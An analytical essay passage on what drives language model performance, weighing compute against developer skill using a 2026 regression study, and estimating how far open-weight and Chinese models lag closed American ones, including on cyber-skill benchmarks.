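Costs show what developers paid for, but not what they got in return. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, and fitted this equation:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

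The score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent and allows for smaller gains near either end.

The coefficient of 0.789 is the return on compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 30 per cent to 49 per cent.

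The period effect is how much better models with the same compute became over time, through progress that all developers share. The developer effect is how much better a company's models did than small developers' models with the same compute and release date. The study estimates this effect for each of ten major developers. The model effect is whatever remains, such as the effect of an unusually good or bad training run.

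The researchers convert these effects into compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

An effect of 0.789 therefore equals that of using ten times the compute. By this measure, shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

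Across all 809 models, training compute explains 32 per cent of the differences in scores and developer effects explain 14 per cent. The developer share is 14–18 per cent in the study's headline result and reaches 34 per cent in one smaller sample. Nearly half the variation in the full sample is unexplained. Among the highest-scoring models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90 per cent of performance to compute.

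### Which developers have a "secret sauce"?

The estimates for individual developers are much less certain than the headline suggests. The ranges below are based on the study's standard errors and would be wider if they included uncertainty about the return on compute.

| Developer | Compute factor, relative to small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
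| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Microsoft | 61 | 37–99 |
| NVIDIA | 61 | 41–92 |

OpenAI might use compute anywhere from five times less efficiently than a small developer to hundreds of times more efficiently. The data do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has a special advantage. The evidence of one is much stronger for Microsoft and NVIDIA, but a large developer effect does not necessarily mean better engineers, because Mertens and colleagues also count better data and the use of a stronger model as a teacher as part of that effect.

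Much of the apparent efficiency of NVIDIA's Minitron 4B comes from compute that NVIDIA had already used to train a larger model. Minitron is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent, and by the study's figures it used about 1/50 of the compute of the first model to do so. NVIDIA made it by cutting down the larger model, then training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, so it appears to leave out the compute that produced the larger model.

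The regression also does not measure much of the skill that Cottier had in mind, because it starts from the number of operations that went into the finished model. A team that keeps its chips busy and avoids failed runs gets more operations for its money, but this does not raise its developer effect. The OPT-175B logbook is mostly about this kind of work.

### The frontier result and the DeepSeek puzzle

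The figure of 80–90 per cent comes from the two models with the highest scores in the first and last periods. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the top model in the last. These shares depend on what level of compute the calculation treats as zero, so the change from one model to another is easier to interpret than the shares themselves. The table gives the contributions in log-odds for the rise in the top score and for the move to smaller models at the 15 per cent level.

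| Contribution | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Change in score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise to GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published that model's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. This is about eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, which xAI released later. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5.

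The estimated return on compute is less certain, because the coefficient falls from 0.789 to 0.467 among the larger half of the major developers' models. At the lower figure, compute would still explain about 70 per cent of the rise to GPT-4.5.

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then became the top model of the last period, and compute remained the largest contributor. However, they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives if all 671 billion parameters process every token. Only 37 billion do, so their figure appears to be too high by a factor of 18.

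The correction reverses the result for this model. V3 actually used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. According to the regression, four times the compute would raise Llama's score from 30 to about 41 per cent, but V3 scored 73 per cent. Most of the gain must have come from better methods, data or training after the main run.

It also helps explain why DeepSeek, which is known for saving compute, has the lowest factor in the table. If the study overstated the compute of all DeepSeek's models by as much as it did V3's, correcting the error would raise the company's factor from 2.3 to about 40. DeepSeek has also made dense models, so the right figure is probably lower. Other developers' factors might change too, because the formula overstates the compute of any sparse model if it counts every parameter.

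After this correction, the frontier evidence suggests that OpenAI reached the highest score by using far more compute than anyone else, and that DeepSeek reached a lower score mainly by using compute better. DeepSeek's score was still far above the best of two years earlier.

### How much the other results can bear

The estimate of a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency depends heavily on the sample. For the 122 models from major developers, the gain is only about twofold and not statistically significant. For the larger half of those models, it is about 50-fold. In the full sample, the whole gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Shared progress is unlikely to have stopped then, so these figures are a poor guide to its speed.

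The data also covers fewer independent training runs than models. Most of it comes from a public leaderboard, where 770 of the entries were built from 211 base models. Someone who downloads a free model and trains it a little further creates a new entry, but nearly all the compute and much of the skill came from the original developer.

The main results rest on one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of hard mathematics problems and found broadly similar results at the frontier, where compute explained about three-quarters of performance. Variation within companies was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on the main benchmark. Some developers may have trained particular models for mathematics, which would make those models look efficient on this test.

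The study also counts only training compute. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, their estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale fell somewhat. The data ends in March 2025, just after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, so it covers little of the reinforcement learning that has become so important since.

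### How far behind are open-weight models?

Another way to compare many developers is to measure how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* gives separate results for particular skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability. A separate 2026 analysis used 17 benchmarks, eight of which had private questions.

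| Comparison | Period or date of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5, reported as about 3 |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI's general index, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Cyber skills, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 |
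| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. For the 2026 estimate, Epoch AI compared the best open model available on each day with the most recent top closed model it had plausibly matched. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted a match if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This is generous, because a model can pass while probably being worse. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the average lag from four months to six.

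The rise from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the earlier estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap varied a lot over the period that estimate covers. The analysis of 17 benchmarks is better evidence of a trend, since it found that the gap was smallest when R1 appeared in January 2025 and then grew on both public and private tests.

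Whether the test questions are private probably matters more than the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Public questions can end up in the training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its index probably understates the gap between them. The index may also understate the gap because leading labs do not always release their best models.

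The private estimate could be too high, though. The analysis measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score. Testers usually try more closed models, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck. They also often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower those models' scores.

The lag in cyber skills depends on task length. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag on AISI's tests had narrowed from the 6–10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

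CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, nevertheless judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability with two closed models from April 2026, which came out after the ones GLM-5.2 had matched. A model that is only a few months behind can therefore be much less capable.

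### What a shortage of compute would predict

These lags seem short given how unequal the developers' resources are. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary from August 2026, expresses surprise that American companies "can't seem to pull away in capabilities" despite such a lead in compute.

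A rough calculation shows how long a lag to expect from compute alone. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. A 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency over roughly 20 months is about 3.5-fold a year. Together they make a leader's effective compute grow about 14-fold a year. A rival with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would then trail by

log 10 ÷ log 14 ≈ 0.87 years

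or 10 to 11 months. If shared efficiency grew more slowly, as it did among the major developers, the predicted lag would be about 15 months.

How much skill could explain depends on which measured lag is right. At 14-fold growth a year, having six to nine times less compute would produce a lag of 8–10 months, so compute could account for nearly all of a lag that long. A four-month lag corresponds to having only 2.4 times less compute, so the followers would have to make up the remaining factor of four in some other way.

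Followers may stay close to the leaders through better engineering. They may also distil leading models, which would make them look skilful when a rival had done much of the work. Followers learn which methods are worth trying from the models that leaders release, as DeepSeek may have done from o1. They might also devote a larger share of their chips to training than a company with many customers can. The lag in months would be the same in each case, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

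The calculation is crude because total spending is not the same as the training compute of one model. It also shows that followers' lag can change even if their compute relative to the leaders' does not. If the leaders' effective compute grew 28-fold a year instead of 14-fold, a rival with a tenth of their compute would trail by about eight months instead of ten or eleven, though it would be just as short of chips.

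Open-weight developers sometimes use more compute than closed ones. In 2024 the gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index briefly closed when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model and Anthropic used 2.7 × 10^25.

Comparing models by country avoids this problem but has others. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Most Chinese developers have had fewer advanced chips than the American leaders, but they also differ in data, staff and customers.
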